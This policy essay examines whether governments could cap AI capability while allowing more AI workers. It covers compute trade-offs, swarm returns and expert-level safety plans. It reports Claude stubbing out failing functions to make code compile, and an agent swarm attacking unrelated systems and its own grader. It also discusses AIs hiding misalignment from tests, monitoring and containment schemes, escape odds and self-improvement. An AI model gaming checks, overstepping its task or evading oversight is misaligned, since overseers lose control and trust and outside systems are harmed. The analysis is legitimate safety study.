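# Smarter AI workers or more of them: how governments could cap AI capability, and what stands in the way

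## AI workers and the two ways to get more from them

An AI worker is an artificial intelligence system that does jobs or long tasks with little supervision, and its operator can run many copies of it at once. A company can get more from its AI workers by making each one more capable or by running more of them, and both use computing power (compute). Some researchers and legislators want governments to stop the growth in capability before it produces superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They would still allow some or all of the growth in the number of AI workers.

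AI workers grew out of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which mostly supplied text for a person to act on. An AI worker takes the actions itself. When programming, it edits files, runs programs, reads the error messages and tries again. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by mid-2026 AI models wrote most of the code that the big AI developers use, while four years earlier they could hardly write one line that made sense.

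### A program rewritten in eleven days

Bun is a widely used tool for running programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Until 2026 it consisted largely of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), estimated that a small team of engineers would need a full year to rewrite the code in Rust. In May 2026 Sumner did it in 11 days by supervising copies of Claude.

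The work began with about three hours of conversation, which Claude turned into a written guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, Sumner set 64 copies of Claude to work on all 1,448. One copy translated a file, two others working separately from the translator were told to find errors in the result, and another applied the corrections. At its peak, this process produced about 1,300 lines of code a minute, none of which worked yet. Sorting out how the parts depended on one another exposed about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. They then worked through Bun's existing tests until the new version passed.

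"Little supervision" needs some qualifying here, because Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems, and changed the instructions each time instead of repairing the code by hand. Two minutes into the full run, for example, the copies began undoing one another's work because they all shared the same files. Later, Claude took an instruction to make the code compile as permission to replace failing functions with empty stand-ins.

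Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the one-year figure is an estimate that no team has tested. The Rust port does seem to be in use. Willison (2026) searched a personal installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found signs of an unreleased Bun version, which fits Sumner's account that the port was already running there. Translation also suits AI workers because the original program shows exactly what the new one should do and the tests catch many departures from it, whereas plenty of office work has neither an original to follow nor tests to catch mistakes.

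A second case went badly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the grader that scored their performance. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm that behaves just as badly might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI competes with Amodei's company, Anthropic, though Amodei adds that milder incidents have happened at Anthropic too.

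### Training once, running many times

An AI worker runs on a neural network, a mathematical structure made of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights by repeating a cycle an enormous number of times. The network attempts a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and a training program scores the attempt and adjusts the weights to improve the score. Researchers measure the total computation, called training compute, in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) put the training compute of the leading models of early 2025 at roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to do that many.

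Training produces a file containing the finished network. Running the network to get an answer or an action is called inference, and the calculation this takes is inference compute. An operator can load the same file onto thousands of sets of chips, and each copy starts with everything the network learned in training, whereas a second human accountant takes as long to educate as the first.

Each running copy of an AI worker occupies chips that draw electricity, so the supply of chips and electricity limits how many copies can run at once. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman estimated that an H100, an Nvidia chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, performs computation roughly comparable to that of a human brain. By that estimate, if the world adds 10 million H100s in a year, it gains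 the raw computation of 10 million brains, compared with the 8 billion that people already have. The comparison is loose because that computation can match the work of a brain only if the software is good enough, and because in practice a large model often runs across several chips that serve many copies together.

Power is the more distant limit. Shulman calculates that capturing 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would supply about a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so chips as efficient as brains could sustain 50,000 brain equivalents per person. Present chips are nowhere near that efficient. More ordinary shortages can come first. Sumner found that giving each of the 64 copies its own set of Bun's files would have filled the machine's disk, so the copies had to share four sets.

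### Capability, number and speed

An accounting office might use 100 AI workers, all copies of one model, to audit companies' books, and its owner might want to get more from them.

One option is to replace the model with a more capable one. Capability is how difficult a task an AI system can complete reliably. Reliability matters a lot in long tasks because small errors compound. Aguirre points out that a worker who gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a 20-step task correctly only about half the time. In a 100-step audit where any error ruins the result, the same worker would succeed about 5% of the time, but one who gets each step right 99.5% of the time would succeed 61% of the time. A seemingly modest improvement in the model can therefore let the office take on an audit it previously had to refuse.

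The owner could instead rent more chips and run 200 copies of the old model rather than 100. The office then completes about twice as many audits of the kind it could already do. A fraud too intricate for one copy to detect may well escape all 200, although copies that check one another's work can catch some frauds that a single copy would miss.

AI workers can also be made faster. On faster hardware, the same model might finish in an hour an audit that used to take it a day. This helps with deadlines and with work that has to happen in sequence, where extra copies wouldn't help. Shulman notes that an AI worker can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while a full-time human employee works about 2,000. At $100 an hour, each copy would do $876,000 worth of skilled labour a year.

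The three are not perfectly separable. An operator can use more inference compute to let each copy think for longer before it answers, and Aguirre observes that this improves at least some abilities. Without retraining the model, our office could use the same chips to run either 100 auditors who think briefly or 10 who each use ten times as much compute on a case, and the 10 might solve fraud cases that the 100 could not. A model's capability therefore depends partly on how much compute its owner uses to run it, which makes a limit on capability harder to write.

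Capability also affects how much extra copies are worth. Shulman roughly estimates that each past doubling of the world's compute brought the computer industry only about a fifth of a doubling in revenue, because computers could do only a small share of the tasks an economy needs and everything else failed to keep pace. As AI takes over more of those tasks, Shulman expects the return to rise to a full doubling or more. Adding AI workers would then greatly increase output even if they were no smarter, just as Japan's economy can be much larger than Singapore's because Japan has many more people.

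Predictions about AI often combine capability and number. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, reports Amodei's forecast that every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. The forecast covers both how capable the AI workers would be (equal to Nobel Prize winners) and how many there would be (50 million), which depends on chips and power. A government could in principle allow either one and restrict the other.

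### Where expert level ends

Expert-level AI matches or somewhat exceeds top human experts across fields, while superintelligence far exceeds them. There is no agreed boundary between the two, and published definitions measure different things.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best individual humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) instead describes systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", or artificial general intelligence, a term with many rival definitions. Aguirre compares AI with humanity's experts as a group, and counts greater speed as well as higher quality.

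These differences would matter to the accounting office. Suppose it grows to 10,000 AI auditors, each only as good as the best human auditor but fifty times as fast. It is hard to call any one of them superintelligent compared with one human, unless speed counts as being much better. But there is a fair case that the whole office, with speed included, is superintelligent at auditing compared with the whole profession. A law against superintelligence might leave this office alone or shut it down, depending on which comparison the drafters had in mind. More generally, *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the enforceability of legal frameworks among the things that definitions can strongly affect.

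Another difficulty, perhaps a more stubborn one, is defining "human level". Aguirre argues that the term has no clear meaning, because people differ enormously in ability and because intelligence has many dimensions along which AI and humans develop unevenly. A model might recall tax law better than any human and still miss a lie that a trainee would catch. If AI keeps improving this unevenly, its strongest skills will be far beyond expert level by the time its weakest reach it, so AI may never be expert-level in everything without already being superintelligent in some things.

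People who want to stop somewhere in this blurred region think AI workers below superintelligence could bring enormous gains. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about one such plan, write that even AI frozen at today's capabilities would bring change on the scale of the internet over 20 years. Supporters of stopping expect that if AI development goes beyond this region, humans will lose effective control of AI or, if the AI stays obedient, a tiny group will gain control of everyone else.

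### Five options

The idea of restraining capability is not new. In 2023 OpenAI suggested that the leading developers might agree to hold its growth to a certain rate per year, in the same statement that warned against trying to stop superintelligence altogether. By December 2026 the choices come down to roughly five:

- With no limit, companies make AI as capable as they can and run as many copies as their chips and power allow.
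- With pacing by the companies, developers keep training new models but raise capability more slowly, so that safety work and outside evaluators can keep up, a course for which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also outlines supporting legislation.
- With a legal ban defined by capability, a government forbids AI that can do certain things, as the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would in the United States.
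- With a cap on compute and research, governments restrict the calculation that goes into training and running AI, as Aguirre proposes, or the research that lets the same calculation produce a more capable model.
- With a shared ceiling that rises by stages, rival countries agree on a level of capability that none of them will exceed and lift it together as evidence of safety accumulates, which is the approach of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

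## How computing power buys ability or numbers

What a capability limit would cost depends on how well a larger number of AI workers can stand in for more capable ones. If a thousand ordinary AI workers could do whatever one brilliant AI worker does, a government could forbid the brilliant one and give up very little. Both run on the same chips, so an operator has to trade one against the other, and a short formula describes the exchange:

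N = C / k(q)

The number of AI workers that can run at once, N, equals the compute available for running them, C, divided by the compute that one worker of capability q needs, k(q). An operator with 1,000 units of compute (an invented figure) can run 1,000 workers that need one unit each, or 100 workers that need ten. The formula excludes training compute because the developer pays for it once, however many copies run afterwards.

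In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many AI agents the supply of AI chips could support. These chips need a fast kind of memory whose supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye therefore converted projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 into a number of chips, then multiplied by the number of agents one chip can run at once. Running day and night, agents built on the most capable models of late 2026 would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If those employees work 40 hours a week, that is about 33 million to 167 million agents. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. One top agent therefore uses as much chip capacity as very roughly 11 to 57 agents on the cheaper model.

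These counts are upper bounds because developers also need chips for training and research. Li and Bye compare only hours of work, not the quality of the work.

C is growing quickly. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Much of the difference comes from newer chips that run agents more efficiently, which lowers k(q) in the formula. But compute is still scarce. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. As long as that continues, operators can't run as many agents as they want at the level of ability they want.

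### Thinking for longer

An operator can change k(q) without changing the model. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each extra token takes compute. The accounting office could therefore use the same chips to run 100 auditors that reason briefly or 10 that reason at length.

This flexibility is fairly new. In April 2024, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) assumed that an AI uses the same compute however hard the problem is, and said this matched how AI models then operated. OpenAI released the first reasoning models five months later. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Longer thinking probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because developers also train reasoning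 models differently.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that developers might first reach expert-level AI by letting a model think at great length. In that case, k(q) at that level would start very high and N very low, which matters a lot for capability limits. Earlier forecasters had expected the first expert-level AI to arrive as an enormous workforce, because training takes so much compute that, once it ends, the same chips could run tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents.

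Greenblatt's rough calculation starts with OpenAI spending about $5 billion a year on compute, or $570,000 an hour. If that spending triples every year for three years, it reaches about $15 million an hour. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would then cost $3,000 an hour, ten times the $300 a human expert charges. The budget would pay for 5,000 AI workers. Because they work about four times as many hours as people do, they would equal about 20,000 human experts, perhaps enough to staff a large research institute but far fewer than hundreds of millions.

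If falling costs let the number of human equivalents grow 50-fold in a year, the 20,000 would become a million. But whatever made expert-level work cheaper would probably make work above expert level cheaper too. By the time a developer could afford a million experts, it might also be able to afford a small number of far more capable AI workers, for about what the first experts had cost. A government that wants plentiful expert-level labour and nothing stronger can't count on a long gap between the two, because they may arrive almost together on the same chips.

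The argument assumes that extra compute keeps raising capability above expert level, and nobody knows how far that continues. If longer thinking stops helping at some point, cheaper compute will only increase the number of experts. Greenblatt also expected experts to be scarce only briefly, perhaps for three months or less, and acknowledged that an operator might get more done with many cheaper workers even when it could afford a few experts.

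### Ten ordinary workers against one strong one

Whether many ordinary workers would get more done than one strong worker using the same compute depends on the task. In an invented example, a strong worker uses as much compute as ten ordinary ones and succeeds at a hard task 50% of the time, while an ordinary worker succeeds 5% of the time. If ten ordinary workers try separately, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 40%, close to the strong worker's 50%.

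On a harder task, the strong worker might still succeed half the time but an ordinary worker only 0.5% of the time. Ten tries by ordinary workers then have a 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%, chance of at least one success, so the strong worker is about ten times as likely to succeed for the same compute.

| Chance that one ordinary worker succeeds | Chance of at least one success in ten tries | Tries needed for an even chance |
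|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 7 |
| 5% | 40% | 14 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 139 |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 1,386 |

If a strong worker uses ten times as much computing power as an ordinary one, ten ordinary workers match it only if each has at least a 6.7% chance of success. Below that, halving the chance roughly doubles the number of tries needed, and if the chance is zero, adding workers doesn't help. Ordinary workers do much better on easy work. If the strong worker gets 99% of routine audits right and an ordinary one gets 90% right, ten ordinary workers will finish about nine good audits while the strong one finishes one.

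The 40% figure holds only if someone can pick out a successful attempt from the ten. Otherwise the operator has to choose one at random, which gives a 5% chance of success. Choosing the most common answer may not help either, because when only 5% of attempts are right, a wrong answer can easily be more common than the right one.

Most real checking falls in between. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also lets through 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts at the 5% task, it accepts all 50 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about a third of the time. With ten tries, the operator gets a correct answer about 27% of the time and a wrong answer that passed the check about 52% of the time. Adding more workers makes it more likely that some answer passes, but it can't raise the success rate above about a third. On the 0.5% task, about 20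 of every 21 accepted answers would be wrong, so a better checker would help far more than another thousand workers.

The tries also have to fail independently. An average success rate of 5% could mean that the worker has a 5% chance at every task of a certain kind, or that it always succeeds at one task in twenty and always fails at the rest. In the second case, ten tries achieve no more than one. Copies of a single model share weights and therefore many blind spots, so their failures are likely to fall somewhere between these extremes. An operator can make the failures less correlated by giving the copies different instructions or by mixing models from different developers, but more tries won't help if no copy can come up with the idea the task requires.

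The rewriting of Bun went well on both counts. The existing tests caught many of the bad translations, and a single copy of the AI could translate almost any of the files on its own.

### What swarms of agents have achieved

The best-known success from using many agents is in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for roughly 90 years mathematicians did not know whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can. The work took 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, that is 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent.

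According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company published the proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A swarm working on such a problem has a nearly perfect way to check its work. This case doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the swarm of 10,000 and how much to the model, which OpenAI has kept for internal use.

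An analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 475*, offers a more controlled comparison. A team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well. Each agent in the team used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time.

Ord finds that this loss grows with the size of the team. Ten times as many agents achieve about as much as one agent would with three to five times as many tokens, because agents, like people in a large team, get in one another's way. The effective gain from multiplying the number of agents by n is n^λ, with λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. If that rate held for very large teams, which nobody has shown, 10,000 agents would be worth somewhere between 80 and 625 times the tokens of one agent. Letting one agent think for longer would use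 far less compute, but it might take years. Ord had hoped that λ would be lower, since a high value makes runaway growth through automated AI research more likely.

Naam (2026) is more sceptical in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* Naam accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but argues that on harder problems the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam cites OpenAI, which came to use 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI experiments also need chips, and a chip shortage would limit the number of experiments however good the agents were. Naam also admits that the experimental data is limited.

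Ord and Naam could both be right, because they measure different things. Ord compares a team of agents with one agent that has more tokens, and extra tokens also bring diminishing returns. Suppose every tenfold increase in tokens raises the success rate on a hard set of problems by 10 percentage points (another invented number). A tenfold increase in agents would then raise it by 5 to 7 points. The success rate could therefore barely move as an operator adds agents, even if poor coordination wastes only a modest share of its compute.

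Better coordination may reduce the loss. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he had expected people would need to design teams of agents carefully, much as they design a company. He now thinks that was a mistake, because the agents have learned to organise the work themselves. This should raise λ somewhat, but it doesn't help much with a problem that none of the agents can solve.

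A stronger worker can also cost less than a weaker one. SciUniverse, a test that Clark describes, has 92 tasks in a mostly automated laboratory, such as working out a molecule's structure from measurements or pressing a powder into pellets. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45.3% of the tasks at an average cost of $40.61 per task. GPT-5 Astra passed 32.5% at $52.37, and Claude Opus 5 passed 30.5% at $46.31. If an operator repeated each task until it passed, and the attempts were independent, a pass would cost about $90 with Fable, $161 with Astra and $152 with Opus. Fable was both the most capable and the cheapest, possibly because it wasted fewer steps, so an operator would have no reason to use more of a weaker model instead. A limit that excluded Fable would make this laboratory's work both worse and more expensive. However, these are prices and not measurements of compute, and three models on one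 test are a small sample.

Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's article on the blog Noahpinion, doubts that the limits of swarms matter much while models keep improving so fast. Those limits would matter a great deal under a capability cap, because the models would stop improving, at least officially, and adding workers would become one of the main ways left to get more out of AI.

### The falling price of a given capability

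The same level of AI ability also gets cheaper every month. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) worked out the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates over three years, using five tests covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, required an OpenAI reasoning model that cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

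If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls 13-fold a year, a strong worker that needs ten units today would need about 0.8 units a year from now, less than an ordinary worker needs today. Ten units can run either one strong worker or ten ordinary ones today, but that trade-off will soon apply to different models. By next year ordinary workers will also need less compute, and some new model will probably need ten units.

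Prices fall faster on some tasks than others. Roodman and Bye found a 16- to 19-fold yearly drop on mathematics and a 7- to 10-fold drop on games. The price of a newly reached score initially falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it. If so, part of the early drop reflects lower profit margins, not a lower k(q).

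Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall in price at 5- to 10-fold. It cites one study that found falls of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In another study it cites, the cost of success fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold on another. All of these studies use tests with answer keys. In an office, somebody has to check work such as an audit before the client sees it. The cost of that person's time isn't falling at these rates, so the price of finished work has probably fallen more slowly than the price of a test score.

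Even on the low estimates, a country that froze capability would still have a fast-growing AI workforce for as long as research into models that need less compute continued. If k(q) at the permitted level falls fivefold in a year, the same chips can run five times as many permitted workers. The same progress would also weaken a cap on compute.

### When extra intelligence stops paying

More AI labour, in whatever form, may run into limits elsewhere in the economy. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part. The intelligence part covers everything that a person could do remotely. The physical part covers whatever needs a body in the room, including some highly skilled work such as surgery. In simplified form, with P for physical output and I for intelligence output, total output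 is

Y = [a·P^ρ + (1 − a)·I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight of the physical part and ρ describes how easily one part can replace the other. When ρ is below zero the two are complements, so that each needs the other, as a cook needs a recipe and a recipe needs a cook. When ρ is above zero they are substitutes.

Whether more intelligence can raise output without limit depends on whether ρ is positive or negative, as an example with invented numbers shows. The two parts have equal weight and both start at 1, so output is 1, and the physical part stays fixed. If ρ is −1, ten times as much intelligence raises output to 1.8, a thousand times as much raises it to just under 2, and no amount can raise it past 2. If ρ is 0.5, ten times as much intelligence raises output to 4.3, a thousand times as much raises it to 266, and output keeps growing without limit as intelligence increases.

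Kording and Marinescu choose complements. They take the value from estimates of how easily machines replace labour in manufacturing, a reasonable starting point, but one that may not describe an economy full of AI workers. They also point out that people with higher IQs aren't proportionately more successful, and that as the number of researchers has grown, each has contributed less to science. The IQ evidence seems weak here, because people differ far less from one another than superintelligence would differ from people. The evidence about researchers is better, but it shows diminishing returns to numbers at least as much as to ability.

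Saturation also depends on P staying fixed while I grows. AI workers might design better robots, speed up construction or turn physical tasks into remote ones, and each of these would raise the ceiling. Carl Shulman expects returns to compute to rise because he expects AI to take over more and more of the tasks that slow everything else down. Kording and Marinescu expect many of those tasks to stay physical and improve slowly.

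Their model counts all intelligence output together, whether from a few brilliant workers or many ordinary ones. If they are right, there would soon be no physical work left for extra intelligence to improve. A capability limit would therefore cost the economy less than its opponents fear, but unlimited numbers of AI workers below the limit would also be worth less than supporters hope.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that AI performance improves predictably with more data, more training and larger models, but each improvement costs more than the last. Getting a system from good to nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than getting it from poor to good. A company that wants to spend as little as possible will often stop partway and pay people to handle what the AI gets wrong.

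If, for example, every halving of the error rate takes ten times as much compute, then closing the gap between the auditor who gets 97% of steps right and one who gets 99.5% right would take nearly 400 times the compute, because the first makes six times as many errors. The gain would also be large, since small errors compound over a long audit. Whether the office should pay for the better auditor depends on what a flawless audit is worth and how cheaply a human could catch the worse auditor's errors.

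Li and colleagues applied their model to visual tasks, such as inspecting products, because there is plenty of data on how accuracy in computer vision improves with spending. They covered 420 tasks in 263 occupations and asked 3,778 workers and other experts how accurate the work has to be. For a single firm that builds its own system, automation would save money on only about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. The share rises sharply when one system serves every firm in the economy.

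That last result matters for AI workers because the costs in this model fall mainly on developing the system. A developer pays them once and can spread them over millions of copies. A general-purpose AI worker sold worldwide is close to the most favourable case possible, so the 11% is a poor guide to how far automation will go. The steep cost of accuracy matters more when it falls in k(q), as it does when accuracy comes from running the AI for longer on each task, because the operator then pays it for every copy and every task. The conclusion also assumes that human workers can correct the AI's mistakes and take over where it stops, which no one can do on a task beyond any human expert.

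### Where numbers can replace ability

Adding workers helps most when a job splits into many parts, each within one worker's ability, and when mistakes do little harm and someone can spot them. Examples include processing invoices, translating documents and converting a large program from one language to another. Searching software for security flaws also qualifies, because a worker that suspects a flaw can usually check by trying to exploit it. For such work, a capability limit would be a relatively small handicap as long as the operator could keep adding copies.

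Checkable work can also be extremely hard. Ordinary AI workers can search for a proof in parallel for as long as the operator keeps paying, and only one needs to succeed. Under a ceiling on capability, great discoveries would still be possible in fields where results can be checked reliably, provided that a permitted worker has some chance of making them. They would take longer and cost more, and past a certain difficulty they would require impractically many tries.

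Having more workers helps much less when each step depends on the one before. A long argument or an evolving plan can't be split into a thousand pieces and worked on all at once. More workers also help much less in contests. A hundred average chess players who vote on their moves will still lose to a grandmaster if none of them understands the strong move, and a company in a hard negotiation is in a similar position. An operator also can't make ten attempts at a decision that can only be made once. A surgeon can't repeat an operation ten times and keep the best result, and a government that picks the wrong economic policy may need years to find out.

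The most important case is probably judgement that can't be tested quickly. A thousand AI workers can propose a thousand research programmes in an afternoon, but choosing the one worth ten years of funding takes the kind of ability that using more workers was supposed to replace.

Many organisations would want a mixture of more and less capable AI workers. In Ide and Talamàs's model, workers try every problem first and pass the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable manager. A worker with knowledge z, on a scale from 0 to 1, solves every problem easier than z and none that are harder, so adding workers with the same knowledge doesn't let the group solve harder problems. If each request for help takes up a share h of the manager's time, one manager can serve 1 / [h(1 − z)] workers. With z at 0.8 and h at 0.1 (again invented figures), one manager can serve 50 workers. They solve 40 of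 their 50 problems themselves, and a manager with knowledge of 0.95 solves seven or eight of the remaining ten. If a worker uses one unit of compute and the manager uses ten, the whole team uses 60 units, while 50 copies of the manager would use 500.

A few very capable workers can therefore be worth a lot even where ordinary ones do most of the work, and a capability limit would remove them. When AI is plentiful but knows less than the best people, Ide and Talamàs find that the people who know more than the AI specialise in the problems it can't solve. Human experts could therefore take the manager's role if the limit were low, but if it were set at expert level, they mostly couldn't solve the problems that the AI workers had failed to solve.

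## What stopping at expert level would protect and give up

A government that stops AI at expert level accepts that problems beyond every human expert will mostly go unsolved until it lifts the limit. Supporters think this gives up little, because most of what people want from superintelligence, such as cures and cheap goods, could come from an enormous AI workforce no more capable than the best people. Some opponents see no danger that would justify a limit. Others think a limit wouldn't work, either because such a workforce would already be as dangerous as superintelligence or because governments would act too late.

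### How much experts could deliver

Carl Shulman's case for explosive economic growth hardly depends on superintelligence. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman considered the objection that extra intelligence might soon stop helping, using weather forecasting as an example. Weather is so chaotic that exponentially more computing power extends a local forecast by only a few days, and an economy a trillion times larger might add another week or so. That economy could still have a million times as many machines. This growth comes from copying, and it works with AI at the upper end of the human range, which an expert-level limit would allow.

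Smarter AI workers would still be worth more than expert-level ones. Shulman guesses that a mind with vastly more education than any human could earn 4 to 16 times as much as a typical person with a graduate degree. If a cap ruled out an AI worth 16 graduates, an office could run 16 copies of a graduate-level AI instead, at least for work that can be split into parts.

Medicine is a harder case. Suppose a new treatment takes five years of thinking and seven years of trials (invented figures). Expert-level AIs that think 100 times as fast as people would cut the five years to 18 days. Superintelligence might cut them to an hour, but patients would wait about seven years either way. Patients would lose much more from the limit if superintelligence could design a treatment that works the first time while expert-level AIs needed three rounds of trials, or if curing some disease depended on an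 idea that no human-level mind would ever have.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the optimistic case in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Plan A is the course that *AI 2040* recommends, and Alexander wrote a little of it. AI would pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the top human geniuses. People would use it for roughly the next ten years to work on nearly all their problems, and the economy would grow by double or even triple digits a year. Alexander compares cancer cures in 2035 with a superintelligence that consumes the solar system in 2033. If that is the choice, the limit gives up very little, but the comparison depends on the assumptions that superintelligence is close and that it would go badly.

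### Why experts might be safer

Alexander expects expert-level AI to be close enough to today's models that current alignment techniques, which try to give AI the goals its developers intend, would mostly still work. If they didn't, the operators would fall back on guarding the AI in data centres whose connections are so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. AI from other companies and countries would monitor everything it did and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence.

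The AI workers would then help solve alignment for their successors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80,000 Hours) that human researchers alone probably couldn't do this in a decade. A billion human-level AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed might manage it in a few years.

Kokotajlo adds that these AI researchers must already be aligned and not deceiving anyone, which is a lot to assume. A misaligned AI that understands its situation could hide its misalignment for as long as that served its goals, so tests might not reveal the problem. The plan therefore depends on getting honest alignment research from AIs that may not be honest. Alexander proposes starting with work that people can check and extending trust gradually. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if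 the world adopts Plan A.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter, in roughly the way humans are smarter than chimpanzees.

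A limit on what each AI worker can do restricts only the quality of its thinking, not its speed or the number of workers. Kokotajlo's billion AI researchers would do 100 billion years of thinking in a calendar year, or about 12 years for every person alive. Even if each were no better than a top human scientist, there is a strong case that the plan for avoiding superintelligence relies on a group that would be both a speed and a collective superintelligence by Bostrom's definitions.

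Whether that defeats the purpose depends on which danger the limit is meant to address. One fear is that a small group will use obedient AI to control everyone else. Such a group would need many soldiers, police and administrators, and expert-level AI would fill those roles very well. Shulman's argument about copying applies equally to military output. For this danger, who owns the AI workers and how many they own matter far more than how clever each worker is.

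A large enough number of AI workers would also overwhelm human oversight. If a million of them worked around the clock and each wrote one report an hour, they would produce 8.76 billion reports a year. A full-time reviewer who reads one an hour gets through about 2,000 a year, so checking them all would take more than four million people. Other AI would have to do most of the checking, and people would lose track of the work long before any single AI worker surpassed them.

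The effect on the risk of escape is less clear. Suppose each worker has a one-in-a-million chance per year of getting out unnoticed. If workers act independently, the chance that at least one escapes in a year is 0.1% with a thousand workers and 63% with a million. But copies share weights, so they are more likely to all behave or all misbehave than this calculation assumes, and the operator can add guards as fast as it adds workers. Limiting each worker's ability does help, because guards of equal ability have a fair chance of recognising an expert's trick, and people can at least understand it afterwards. A much smarter AI might use a method that nobody had thought to guard against.

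No particular number of fast expert AIs amounts to superintelligence. For practical purposes, an AI workforce has become what the limit was meant to prevent once the people responsible for it can no longer stop or replace it. How soon that happens depends on the number of copies and on how their work is divided and monitored.

### How workers at the limit could break it

Bostrom also argued that any one of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. This is the most serious problem with capping AI at expert level.

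AI that matches top experts across fields also matches them at AI research. A developer that reaches the limit can therefore put as many copies on that research as its chips allow. Shulman pictures the supply of outstanding AI researchers growing from 10,000 to 10 million or more. The copies find better methods, which let the same chips train a more capable model. If nothing forbids it, the developer trains that model and puts it to work on the research, so the next round goes faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term recursive self-improvement for the end of this process, when an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that it had not reached that point.

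A capability limit breaks the loop at the training step by forbidding the developer to build the better model. But unless the law also restricts research, researchers will keep learning how to build it. After five years, a company or country that broke the limit might need only a short training run instead of a long research programme. It would also have far more chips. Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement collapsed, developers could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they had when they stopped.

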